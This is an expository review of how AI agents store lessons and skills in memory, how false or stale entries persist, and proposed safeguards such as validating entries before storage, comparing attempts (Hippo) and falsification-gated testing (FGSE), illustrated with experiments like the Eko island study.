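# Safeguards on what AI agents write to memory: tests before storing, evidence records, expiry and review

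## How agents store lessons and skills, and how mistakes persist

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program that runs the model in a loop. On each turn the model produces text, and the program carries out any action the text requests (a search, a terminal command, a purchase) and returns the result to the model. In the simplest design, the program discards all of this when the task ends. Many developers now add a memory, which is text, records or code that the program stores outside the model's weights and gives back to the model in later tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on systems that keep such information between tasks. According to the survey, an agent with memory can avoid repeating work, adapt to a particular user or codebase, and improve over time without retraining.

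Memory can also make a mistake last. An error by an agent that starts every task afresh affects only that task, but an agent with a memory can store a wrong conclusion and act on it in every related task for months. Judging the proposals for preventing this depends on knowing what agents store and how the stored material enters their later decisions.

### What an agent keeps between tasks

The rawest form of agent memory is the trajectory, the record of an agent's actions and observations in one attempt. For a coding agent, this would be every command it ran and all the terminal output. Agents also store facts, such as the location of a configuration file or a customer's preferred currency. A lesson is a general rule or piece of advice that the agent infers from one or more past attempts, such as "run the formatter before committing, or the build fails". A skill is a procedure stored as code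 or written instructions for reuse.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) lists several methods for storing lessons and skills. Reflexion (2023) keeps verbal reflections after failed attempts. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable workflows from past trajectories, and ReasoningBank distils strategies from both successes and failures. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, builds a library of code skills.

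Trajectories, lessons and skills differ in how much inference they contain. A trajectory only records what happened, so it may be incomplete but is seldom false. A lesson generalizes to cases the agent has not yet met, often from only one or two that it has. A skill also generalizes, but this is harder to notice because the agent can run the stored code without reconsidering the circumstances in which it first worked.

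### The memory cycle

The cycle begins when an agent attempts a task and produces a trajectory. A model, often the same one that made the attempt, then summarises the trajectory. The prompt for this step can depend on the result. ReasoningBank, for example, uses one prompt for successful trajectories and another for failed ones. Next, the program writes the summary into storage. Ding and colleagues include validation as a separate stage at this point and call it "the missing gate".

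At the start of a later task, the program retrieves stored entries and adds them to the model's input. It either loads a whole file or searches for the entries that best match the task. The model then acts on that input, and the new trajectory goes through the same steps. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop across tasks, in which the model's parameters stay fixed and the agent adapts only through its stored experience and how it uses that experience. Unless the program also stores how an entry came about, a guess from one bad session looks much the same to the model as a rule that has worked fifty times.

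### The Eko experiment

An MIT experiment lets us see this cycle closely, because the researchers could read everything the agents wrote and then remove parts of it. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed thirteen copies of an agent called Eko on a simulated island and left each one alone there for thirty hours with no assigned task. Eko is an off-the-shelf coding assistant (Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.7) that controls a simulated body through six text commands, including Place, which sets a held object down at a chosen position, and Throw, which launches it. The tallest of the island's raised platforms is a column called the Spire. The island also has twelve cubes, a ring, and a rock that produces extra cubes when it lands hard enough.

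Every hour the program restored the island to its initial state and cleared the model's context, so only the agent's own files survived. One file was an event log that the agent could add to but was not supposed to delete from. Another held techniques and knowledge. Five minutes before each reset, the program prompted the agent to update its files. At the start of the next hour, it loaded the full knowledge file and a one-line summary of every logged event. The knowledge file's template included instructions to distinguish what the agent had verified from what it only suspected, and to rewrite a belief as soon as evidence disproved it. In practice, the files grew roughly linearly and the agents rarely deleted anything.

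After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four goals and one hour for each. They gave the same goals to thirteen otherwise identical agents with blank memory files. Since the two groups shared the same weights, any systematic difference had to come from the files. The experienced agents generally did better. The original twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of the thirteen novices. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, and the novices put 3.5. But when the goal was a single tower as tall as possible, the groups scored about the same, and two experienced agents stacked only four blocks, fewer than the worst novice.

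The researchers then chose three agents, erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from each agent's two memory files, and ran the intact and edited versions five times on each goal. Without its notes on breaking the rock, Agent 2 averaged two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other three goals did not change. Agent 7's files held a false rule that Place cannot stack blocks reliably and that Throw should be used instead. When the researchers erased this rule, Agent 7's score for the tallest tower rose significantly.

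Only the text changed, so this is better evidence than a comparison between agents with good and bad notes would be. It does not show how common such notes are, because Cloos and colleagues picked the three agents and the five runs in each condition repeat a single memory history. An early web page for the project, *Is this Machine Playing?*, mentions an agent whose "false superstition" about block placement cut its tower count by an order of magnitude. The page does not identify the agent or the comparison behind the figure, so the memory edits are stronger evidence.

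### Three sources of entrenched error

An entrenched error is a false or overly broad entry that stays in memory and keeps influencing later tasks. Such errors arise in three ways, and a check that catches errors that arise in one way may miss those that arise in another.

Some lessons are false from the start. Eko's Agent 12 recorded that jumping lifts the body by about two centimetres and is useless for climbing, and labelled the claim "verified". Other agents recorded jumps of roughly six metres. The same model that made the faulty measurement also assigned the label, so the label made the claim seem more certain without adding evidence.

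A false lesson can also come from bad luck, even when nothing is measured wrongly. Nakayashiki tested this in 256 synthetic worlds, each with a recurring task and two interchangeable tools. A log of several hundred past runs showed that one tool succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the other 50 to 70%. In a scripted run, the better tool failed by chance, and a model wrote a lesson about it using ReasoningBank's instructions. A fresh session of the same model then received the lesson and the full log, which held enough evidence to overrule it. It picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Most of the effect came from worlds where the log left open whether failures were independent of one another, so avoiding a tool that had just failed was not clearly a mistake. A smaller effect remained where the log showed that they were independent.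 The experiment covers one lesson, read once, in a constrained choice, and five of the eleven models showed little or no effect.

Other lessons start from a real failure but generalize too far. Eko's Agent 9 had recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed. When it later tried again from a greater height, the placement worked, which suggests that it had drawn too broad a rule from a real failure. Agent 7's rule about towers may have a similar origin. In its third hour, it tried to build a twelve-block tower and got repeated error messages because its own body was in the way. Cloos and colleagues do not connect this episode with the rule, so the link is a guess. One of the novice agents got the same error message during its test hour, concluded that it had tried to place a block where it was standing, moved the target to one side, and went on to stack five-block towers with Place.

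A correct technique can still do harm when an agent uses it on tasks it doesn't suit. Agent 1 had discovered that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher. Erasing this from its files increased the time it needed to throw a block onto the Spire from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But the agent then got more objects onto the Spire when that was the goal, probably because it went back to Place, which is slower but more reliable. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports the same pattern for free-form lessons, which often help on cases close to the one that produced them but can do harm on boundary cases, where the rule seems to apply but doesn't. Broad, underspecified lessons did more harm on boundary cases and on tasks the agent had previously solved.

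The last source of mistakes is stale entries, which were true when the agent wrote them but no longer are. The Eko experiment provides little evidence on this because the island's physics never changed. Ding and colleagues describe two ways it happens elsewhere. A months-old summary can override fresh evidence because it is a stronger retrieval match, and an agent can replay a skill in a situation the skill no longer fits. They describe these as risks and don't report how often they occur.

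An entry can also become inaccurate while the agent maintains it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "semantic drift" for the gradual distortion of facts through repeated summarising. It is perhaps best to treat each rewrite as a new write to memory, since it can introduce a falsehood or drop a qualification just as the first one could.

### Why a wrong entry lasts

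Experience may not correct these errors, because a wrong rule affects which facts the agent encounters. The agent retrieves an entry in situations similar to the one that produced it, where the entry has the most influence. Agents also tend to imitate what they retrieve, which is called experience-following.

When an entry advises against something, the agent stops collecting evidence about it. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets several timeouts from an online service, stores the conclusion that the service failed, and avoids it in later sessions. The cause might have been a temporary limit on the number of requests, but the agent cannot find out if it never calls the service again. Agent 12 similarly turned its measurement into advice ("Don't waste time trying to walk onto mesas") and never stepped onto a raised platform, either in its thirty hours or in the tests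 that followed.

Where the entry recommends an action, the agent does collect evidence, but the evidence is one-sided. An agent that always throws its blocks will log some towers that stood and some that fell, all built by throwing. A later summary of that log can support the conclusion that throwing works or that towers are difficult, but not that placing the blocks would have been better, because the log has no towers built that way. Each pass through the cycle then adds trajectories that seem to support the rule, although the rule helped produce them.

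Contrary evidence does not always remove a rule either. According to the catalogue of Agent 7's activities, which a language model compiled from the transcripts, the agent placed a block on top of the rock in hour 27. The rule against stacking with Place was still in its files at the end. A rule that only calls a method unreliable can still seem correct after a few successes.

Deleting a bad entry may come too late. *More Memory, Worse Agents* notes that deletion does not revise the trajectories the agent produced under the entry's influence or remove further lessons drawn from them, so the error can reproduce itself. Lam and colleagues write that errors accumulate and persist in a memory the agent keeps rewriting, whereas an error in a system that looks things up in a fixed collection of documents affects a single retrieval. In the Eko experiment, the researchers searched both files and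 erased every mention of a belief, which is much more thorough than removing one line.

Agents sometimes correct false entries. Agent 10 recorded that it had mastered juggling two blocks after a program reported ten successful cycles out of ten, a cycle being one catch and rethrow of each block. It then ran the program for fifty cycles, and all fifty together took 2.4 seconds. A single throw needs about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent worked out that it had been grabbing the blocks almost as soon as it released them. It added a log entry withdrawing the earlier claim, rewrote the recipe, and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. It found the error because it kept juggling after recording the false entry, and the longer run gave an impossible time. Agents 7 and 12 avoided any test of that kind because of what their notes said.

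Proposals for dealing with entrenched errors fall into roughly six groups. The first, which includes *When Should Agents Remember?*, would test a lesson before storing it. The second would let the agent store anything as long as it records its reasons, so that it can drop a conclusion when those reasons no longer hold. The third, which includes Lam and colleagues, would give entries less weight as they age, and some would have the agent re-check an entry before relying on it. The fourth would periodically re-run the tests for skills and retire any that fail. The fifth, which includes *More Memory, Worse Agents*, takes the more radical approach of keeping the raw experience and using lessons only temporarily. The sixth would let people decide what stays. The groups disagree about whether a model can judge its own lessons, what an agent should do when there is no easy test, and whether the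 safeguards prevent enough harm to justify using them.

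## Why reflection needs feedback from outside the model

Most of these proposals assume that a language model's comments on its own work tend to help when they are based on a signal from outside the model, such as a failed test, and are unreliable otherwise. If that is right, an agent should not store a lesson that rests only on the model's assessment of its own attempt.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines an external observation as one that originates outside the inference that produced the answer. Program output qualifies, but a critique from a second model call does not if that call sees only what the first one saw, because the critique is then another inference from much the same record.

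### What Reflexion does

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives an agent a memory of its own failures by dividing the work into three roles. An Actor, which is a language model, attempts the task. An Evaluator scores the trajectory, often only as pass or fail. After a failure, another model call reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead. The program adds this text to memory, keeping only the last one to three reflections, then resets the environment and has the Actor try the same task again with those reflections in its prompt. The loop ends when the Evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

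The Evaluator's signal differed from task to task. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the environment reveals only whether the task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues wrote a rule that triggered reflection if the agent had repeated an action and received the same response more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions. With this rule the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, the program compared each answer with the correct one and reported whether it was right. Accuracy rose by about 20 points, but an agent in real use would not have the correct answers for comparison.

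For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and ran its code against them. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. On a similar benchmark, MBPP, it fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. The quality of the tests probably explains the difference. Programs that passed the model's own tests were still wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP, and the loop stops once a program passes, even if the program is wrong.

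Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, on 50 hard Rust programming problems. The plain model solved 60%. Adding reflection without tests lowered this to 52%, which they attribute to harmful edits the agent made because it could not tell whether its code was already correct. Adding tests without reflection left it at 60%, and adding both raised it to 68%. These results fit the premise that reflection needs outside feedback, but each eight-point difference is only four problems.

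### Self-correction without the answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) re-examined several methods that had reported gains from self-correction, including Reflexion. Some of the earlier experiments stopped asking for revisions as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one, so revision could raise the score but never lower it. Huang and colleagues ran the revisions both with this stopping rule and without it, leaving the model to decide whether to keep its answer. Two of their benchmarks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The table gives accuracy in percent.

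| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revision stopped by the answer key | Two rounds of revision without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than a wrong answer correct. Accuracy fell sharply on CommonSenseQA partly because the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, and asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them.

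Huang and colleagues also found two ways a comparison can make self-correction look better than it is. One is to ignore how many responses each method uses. On GSM8K, letting copies of a model debate their answers reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. The other is to start from a weak prompt. In one earlier experiment, the model had to write a passage using a list of concepts, but the first prompt didn't make clear that it had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues included this requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction reduced that to 75.1%.

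*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work up to May 2024, found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. Prompting can work on unusually suitable tasks, such as those where the model can split its answer into parts and check each one. Reliable external feedback also works, as does fine-tuning on a large set of training examples. The survey classes Reflexion's HotpotQA runs as unrealistic because they used the answer key, and its game and programming runs as a fair use of external feedback. Reflexion is therefore reasonable evidence for lessons based on feedback from a test or an environment, but poor evidence for lessons that a model writes unaided.

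### Tests on newer models

These results come from models that are now old, and newer work weakens the blanket claim that models cannot correct themselves. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models, some of them trained for reasoning, to reconsider their answers without new evidence. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Some of the gains in accuracy were large.

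Zhang separates two rates. The recovery rate R is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the harm rate H is the share of right answers that it spoils. If A is the accuracy of the first answers, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H.

A more accurate model has more right answers that revision can spoil. If a model starts at 95% accuracy and revision spoils only 2% of its right answers, it must correct 38% of its wrong ones to break even. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model that starts at about 92% on GSM8K, corrected 27 answers and spoiled 31.

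The largest gain on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0%, calls for some caution. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, Llama-2, an older but much larger model, started at 62% on a sample of the same problems. Llama-3.1-8B's low starting point suggests that the first prompt or the answer format lowered its initial score, which is the weak-baseline problem again. Zhang also notes that the settings did not all use the same procedure. Even so, the results vary too much to support a general rule that reconsidering does harm.

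There is less agreement about why self-correction fails. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) attributes most of the failure to models not noticing their errors. In its tests of four open-weight model families, text inserted from outside to signal doubt steered the models away from wrong paths. Yet the models solved fewer than 40% of cases even when the error had already been located, so failing to notice errors cannot be the only problem. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), which compares models with human revisers, finds that the weakest step varies by task and by model. On tasks with objective answers, revision behaves like generating the answer again, since the new prompt contains no new information.

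Better models may not solve the problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a result by Li (2026) that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones do, because their remaining errors are deeper. If so, a stronger agent will write fewer bad lessons but catch a smaller share of those it does write.

### Crediting the right lesson

The main objection to relying on outcomes is that they don't identify which lesson is correct. A test result shows whether an attempt worked, but the agent still has to infer why, and a long trajectory has many possible explanations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a failing test can expose a symptom without identifying its cause.

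An agent can succeed after a reflection that is only partly useful, as in an example that Shinn and colleagues present as a success. In ALFWorld, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then walked to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried to switch the lamp on there. Nothing happened. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1, which was true and useful. It also concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, which was irrelevant. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, again picked up the mug first, and switched on the lamp. Because this attempt succeeded, a check on the outcome would approve the whole reflection, including the advice about order that the agent had not followed.

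An agent may also succeed the second time without any help from the lesson. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) measured this on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. The agent solved 38.8% of the tasks on its first attempt, and allowing three attempts added 10.9 points. The paper's own method has the agent reflect only after a verified failure, then trains the lesson into a small set of added weights. It reached 55.8%, which was 10.3 points better than placing the reflections in the prompt, so the written reflections apparently did worse than plain retries. These same-task gains have the flaw that Huang and colleagues described, because the check on GAIA compares the answer with a reference. Lessons learned on the easier tasks also raised success on harder, unseen ones by 10.5 points, which is better evidence.

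Even a real improvement from memory may not come from what the memory contains. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhao and others in which replacing condensed lessons with meaningless symbols did not consistently reduce success.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Song and colleagues designed Hippo, a memory system, to address this problem. The agent attempts each task eight times with the same model and memory. The same model then acts as a judge and accepts an attempt only if the outcome was right and the reasoning sound. It writes a reflection on every other attempt, including those that succeeded for the wrong reasons.

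The model next compares the eight attempts. If the judge accepted all of them, memory stays as it is. Otherwise, the model writes one candidate lesson. If most attempts succeeded, the lesson warns against the errors in the rest. If only a few succeeded, it describes the decisions that set them apart. If half succeeded, it gives both a strategy and a mistake to avoid. If none succeeded, it summarises the failures and may recommend only actions that the evidence supports. Finally, the model compares the candidate with related entries, discards duplicates, and settles conflicts by recording when each piece of advice applies. It replaces an outdated entry by adding a new one and deleting the old.

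The task, model and memory are the same in all eight attempts, so they cannot explain why only some succeeded. Neither can a habit that appears in both successes and failures, such as picking up the mug first. The comparison is still weaker evidence than an experiment, because successful attempts may differ from failed ones in several ways and the model chooses which difference to record.

WebArena, a set of working test websites, shows why a correct outcome is not enough. The right answer to some of its questions is "N/A", and the automatic grader sometimes accepts an empty response. Of 7,937 attempts that the grader accepted, the judge flagged 412 as flukes, and 345 of those gave no answer. Two people reviewed a sample of 200 accepted attempts, and the judge agreed with them on 183 of the 194 cases they settled. But the judge could see the reference answers, so this doesn't show how well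 it would detect flukes without them.

In an earlier version of Hippo, one task was to find which of a user's code repositories had more than 100 stars. The correct answer was N/A, and the stored lesson was to return N/A if none passed the threshold. The agent then retrieved this lesson for three similar tasks where some repositories did pass, and failed all eight attempts at each. A later version stored instructions to sort the user's projects by stars and check the counts, and the agent succeeded every time. That version excluded flukes and also hid the reference answer from the model writing the lesson, so either change could explain the improvement.

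Song and colleagues tested the longer-term effect on a sequence of 450 programming tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol. They periodically measured success on the first 50 tasks and on 50 unseen ones. Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank helped at first, then fell below the agent with no memory on both sets while their stores kept growing. After 400 tasks, Hippo solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, 24 and 22 points above the better of the other two methods. It held 83 entries, compared with 270 for Agent Workflow Memory and 665 for ReasoningBank. Song and colleagues suggest that new entries crowd out useful old ones and that false lessons mislead the agent on later tasks, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects. A version of Hippo that only added entries reached 72% and 66%, so deletion and replacement account for much of the difference.

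On the main benchmarks, Hippo raised the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol from 64.2% to 72.9% on WebArena and from 81.5% to 88.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The agent updates its memory only after all eight attempts at a task, so these gains come from lessons learned on earlier tasks. But many WebArena tasks are close variants of one another, which makes those lessons easier to reuse.

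Most of the WebArena gain seems to come from comparing attempts. When the model summarised each attempt separately and only added entries, it scored 61.3%, below the agent with no memory. Comparing the attempts, again with nothing deleted, raised this to 70.1%. Letting the model freely rewrite old entries lowered the score to 54.6%, which supports Lam and colleagues' worry about repeated rewriting.

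In the SWE-bench test, the judge saw neither the official result nor the reference solution, which complicates the claim that reflection needs feedback from outside the model. But the judge did see the record of each attempt, which would include the output of any code the agent ran, so it wasn't relying on the model's opinion alone. Song and colleagues acknowledge that because one model performs the task, judges it and updates the memory, its blind spots can still let a wrong lesson through.

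They also propose that any system of this kind should beat simple retries. On four of the WebArena sites, the agent with no memory succeeded in 64.3% of attempts and solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight tries. Hippo's average per attempt on those sites is 71.8%. Comparing 71.8% with 73.6% doesn't settle whether Hippo meets the standard, because an agent that retries needs some way to recognise its successful attempt. Hippo's reported extra cost of 12.4% per task leaves out the main expense, which is making eight attempts per task, because the agent with no memory made eight as well.

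## Testing skills and lessons before storing them

A write gate is a check that a candidate entry must pass before the program stores it for reuse. The main reason to use one is that the test happens once, while the agent may use the entry in hundreds of tasks. Testing a lesson with forty trial runs takes far more work than the task that produced it, but little compared with the four hundred later tasks that a false lesson could spoil. Testing before storage also avoids having to undo a bad entry's effects on later trajectories and lessons. The files and error messages behind the lesson are also still available to test against, because the agent has just finished the task.

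Few memory systems test entries before storing them. According to Ding and colleagues, most use a fixed rule to extract entries from what the agent observes, and don't treat storage as a decision that needs controlling. Only 68 of the 435 works in their survey address how an agent decides what to keep.

### Running code before storing it

Code is the easiest kind of entry to test, because a program can run it. *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes an early example, the Minecraft agent Voyager. One model call proposes the next task based on the character's surroundings and inventory, and another writes a JavaScript program to carry it out. After the program runs in the game, a third call, the critic, judges whether the task succeeded and explains any failure, such as having too little iron for a sword. The agent uses that feedback to retry failed tasks and stores successful programs in a skill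 library, where later programs can build on them.

*Voyager* (2023) tests a program by running it in the game and then having a critic model judge the result, a step the paper calls self-verification. A program that crashes is unlikely to pass, but one that works only where the character happened to be standing can easily pass.

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares the checks in 19 systems that create skills. Eleven run unit tests, which are small automatic checks on code, usually in a sandbox isolated from other systems. Four rely only on another model's judgment, one on human review and one on a score from reinforcement learning. Two have no check. The count of eleven is probably a little high, because the survey treats Voyager's critic as a unit test. One system in the survey uses proof instead of running the skill. It translates the skill's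 instructions and code into logical rules, then checks whether the skill could leak data or gain permissions it shouldn't have.

Different checks catch different faults in a skill. Suppose an agent writes a script that reads the total from a supplier's invoice. Running the script would reveal a missing library, and comparing its output with the known total on one invoice would show that it worked once. Neither check would reveal that the script reads "1.250,00" as 1.25 instead of 1,250, because that happens only with invoices from countries that use a decimal comma. To find out whether a skill works elsewhere, the tester has to choose cases that differ from the original.

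*SKILLFOUNDRY* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds skills from scientific software, documentation and papers rather than from an agent's own attempts. The system checks mainly whether the skills run. It runs every candidate under the conditions the skill declares, and uses mock data to check that the skill accepts all the inputs it claims to and gives the same output each time. Skills that need a computing cluster must also run on one. When a skill fails, the system repairs and retests it until it passes or the system gives up on it.

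All 286 skills in the library had passed, but only skills that passed were kept, so the pass rate doesn't measure their quality. Repeatedly repairing a skill against the same tests can also fit it to the tests rather than to the job. Shen and colleagues call their checks only a screening step, and they measured usefulness separately on a benchmark of scientific problems. With the skills, a coding agent's average accuracy rose from 61.2% to 66.7%, with gains on five of six datasets. The agent's code ran successfully every time with or without the skills, so the improvement can't have come from fewer failed runs. The experiment didn't compare tested skills with untested ones, so it is stronger evidence for having the library than for testing skills before storing them. The tests took little time compared with finding material and writing the skills.

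Badhe and colleagues point out that none of the skill formats they reviewed lets anyone check a skill's written instructions or trigger condition before the agent uses it. In free-form lessons, the trigger is often the part that is wrong.

### Treating a lesson as a hypothesis

*When Should Agents Remember?* proposes Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), a method for testing lessons before storing them. In the paper's preliminary study, errors still accumulated when agents kept only lessons that improved the original task. FGSE therefore treats each lesson as a hypothesis and looks for cases where it fails.

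Each candidate lesson has four fields. In one of the paper's examples, the precondition is that the user wants a round-trip flight and has given the origin, destination and dates. The behaviour change is to select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching. The expected effect, which a program can check, is that the search contains both dates and the round-trip setting. The last field names the verifier, the program that decides whether the whole task succeeded, here by inspecting the booking database.

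After each task, a language model proposes up to three candidates. A small model or a matching rule scores how well any given situation fits a candidate's precondition, from 0 to 1, and the lesson takes effect at 0.5 or above. FGSE adds the candidate to a temporary copy of the agent's state and compares results with and without it on 40 test tasks, or probes:

- Eight transfer probes meet the precondition but differ from the original task in wording, tools or details.
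- Sixteen counterexample probes look for harm. They include cases near the 0.5 cut-off, similar tasks outside the precondition, related tasks that the agent already solves, and decoys that resemble the original but need different behaviour.
- Sixteen regression probes repeat archived tasks that the agent already solves, to see whether the lesson breaks any of them.

The probes come from past tasks, altered versions of the original, and tasks that a language model writes. FGSE discards any probe that the verifier can't score consistently.

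Let d be the change in a probe's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent has the lesson. FGSE calculates three estimates and stores the lesson only if all three meet their thresholds.

| Estimate | Calculation | Condition for storing |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | average of d over the transfer probes | at least 0.03 |
| Failure rate | share of counterexample probes where d is negative or the expected effect is missing | at most 0.05 |
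| Regression damage | average loss over the regression probes, counting any gain as zero | at most 0.01 |

The expected effect presumably counts only where the lesson applies. Otherwise a correctly booked one-way flight would fail for lacking a return date.

If a lesson has enough gain but causes too much harm, FGSE may narrow its precondition once and test it again. A lesson that still fails doesn't enter the memory that the agent searches. If a lesson passes, FGSE stores the probes and their results with it. It then keeps a running average of how often the lesson misses its expected effect or the task scores too low. If the average rises above 0.10, FGSE stops retrieving the lesson but keeps the record. Unlike scheduled repeat tests, this monitoring depends on the agent using the lesson.

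### One lesson from proposal to storage

Suppose a coding agent's commit fails the build because the code is badly formatted. The agent runs a formatter, the build passes, and a model proposes a lesson. Its precondition is that the task ends with a commit, and its behaviour change is to run the formatter on the whole project before committing. The expected effect is that any formatting check passes. The verifier is the project's build and tests, plus a rule against changing unrelated files.

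On the eight transfer probes, the agent succeeds three times without the lesson and six times with it, a gain of 3/8, or 0.375. It fails two of the 16 counterexample probes, a failure rate of 0.125, because those projects have no formatting check and the formatter rewrites hundreds of files unrelated to the task. One regression probe fails for the same reason, so the damage is 1/16, or 0.0625. A gate that tested only for improvement would store this lesson, but both measures of harm exceed their limits.

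FGSE then looks for a narrower precondition that would separate the failures from the successes. It scores each candidate by adding the share of safe probes the candidate would exclude to the share of failures it would still include. "The build includes a formatting check" excludes one of the 22 safe probes and both failures, which gives a score of 1/22 + 0, or about 0.05. That is low enough to try, so FGSE rewrites the precondition, builds new probes and repeats the test. The agent now succeeds on six transfer probes instead of four, a gain of 0.25, with no failures or damage, and FGSE stores the narrower lesson.

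FGSE handled a real lesson in much the same way. The lesson was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule", and it failed three of 16 counterexample probes. FGSE narrowed it to requests to change the time of exactly one existing event, which reduced its gain from 10.4% to 7.6% but eliminated the failures. Another lesson was to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It helped on several transfer probes but failed five of 16 counterexamples, some of which contained planted instructions. FGSE rejected it because no narrower precondition cleanly separated the failures.

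### Results and cost

The researchers tested FGSE with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, all well behind current models. With DeepSeek-V3.1, FGSE completed 39.8% of WebArena tasks and an average of 78.8% of the goals in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app use. ACE, a method that maintains an evolving playbook of advice, reached 26.4% and 68.2% with the same model. The strongest WebArena competitor came closer, scoring 36.7% with GPT-4o, compared with 39.2% for FGSE.

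The figures on harm bear more directly on the gate. With DeepSeek-V3.1, 3.6% of the lessons that FGSE stored lowered scores on separate tasks, compared with 7.9% for ACE. The researchers also removed or replaced one part of FGSE at a time:

| Version | WebArena success (%) | AppWorld completion (%) | Harmful stored lessons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FGSE | 39.8 | 78.8 | 3.6 |
| Free-text lessons instead of four fields | 35.6 | 72.9 | 11.3 |
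| No transfer probes | 36.8 | 74.9 | 8.2 |
| No counterexample probes | 37.4 | 75.8 | 10.6 |
| No regression probes | 38.2 | 76.9 | 8.1 |
| No narrowing | 37.1 | 75.4 | 4.4 |
| A model's judgment instead of a verifier | 36.7 | 74.1 | 9.4 |
| No monitoring after storage | 39.0 | 77.2 | 6.5 |

Removing the counterexample probes lowered the WebArena success rate by only 2.4 points but nearly tripled the share of harmful lessons, so anyone tracking only the success rate could easily miss the damage. The version that used a model as judge also stored many more harmful lessons, which is relevant to whether a model can approve its own lessons. Writing lessons as free text did the most harm, which suggests that requiring the model to state when a lesson applies matters as much as testing it.

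In one run, FGSE stored 104 of 380 candidates. It rejected another 101 that improved performance enough on the transfer probes but failed 22.8% of the counterexamples on average. A gate that checked only for improvement would have kept those too, about doubling the number of stored lessons and adding mostly bad ones.

The gate also takes more runs than the simple argument for it suggests, because rejected candidates must be tested too. At the default of 40 probes each, testing 380 candidates takes 15,200 trial runs with the lesson in place, or 146 for each of the 104 stored. This excludes narrowing and the runs without the lesson, some of which the program could reuse. The reported experiments took about 555,000 model calls and 841,000 verifier calls, but these totals include the competing methods, so they can't be used to work out the calls per lesson. Choosing the probes well reduces the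 number of runs needed. With eight probes, FGSE's targeted selection found roughly twice as many bad lessons as random selection. Much heavier testing reduced harm only slightly.

### Small samples and weak tests

Sixteen counterexample probes are too few to establish a failure rate below 5%. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a lesson must pass every probe. If the probes are independent, a lesson that fails 10% of the time still has about a 19% chance of passing all 16. A lesson that fails exactly 5% of the time, which the rule is meant to allow, has a 56% chance of rejection. The usefulness test is looser still, because one extra success in eight is a gain of 12.5%, four times the threshold, and could happen by chance. To reduce the role of luck, the researchers used repeated runs, with matching random seeds where the environment allowed it.

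*When Should Agents Remember?* includes a proof that lessons passing the gate meet the limits with high probability, but the proof covers a stricter rule than the one used in the experiments. The stricter rule allows for sampling error by comparing confidence bounds with the thresholds, while the experiments compare the raw estimates. The stricter rule would also need far more probes. With three candidates and a 5% chance of error split equally among the three estimates, the paper's formulas require a little over 200 counterexample probes with no failures and almost 1,400 regression probes with no damage. Even then, the guarantee covers only cases like the ones the probes represent. The precondition score both helps choose the probes and decides when the agent uses the lesson. If the score is wrong about some type of task, the probes may miss the cases where the lesson will misfire.

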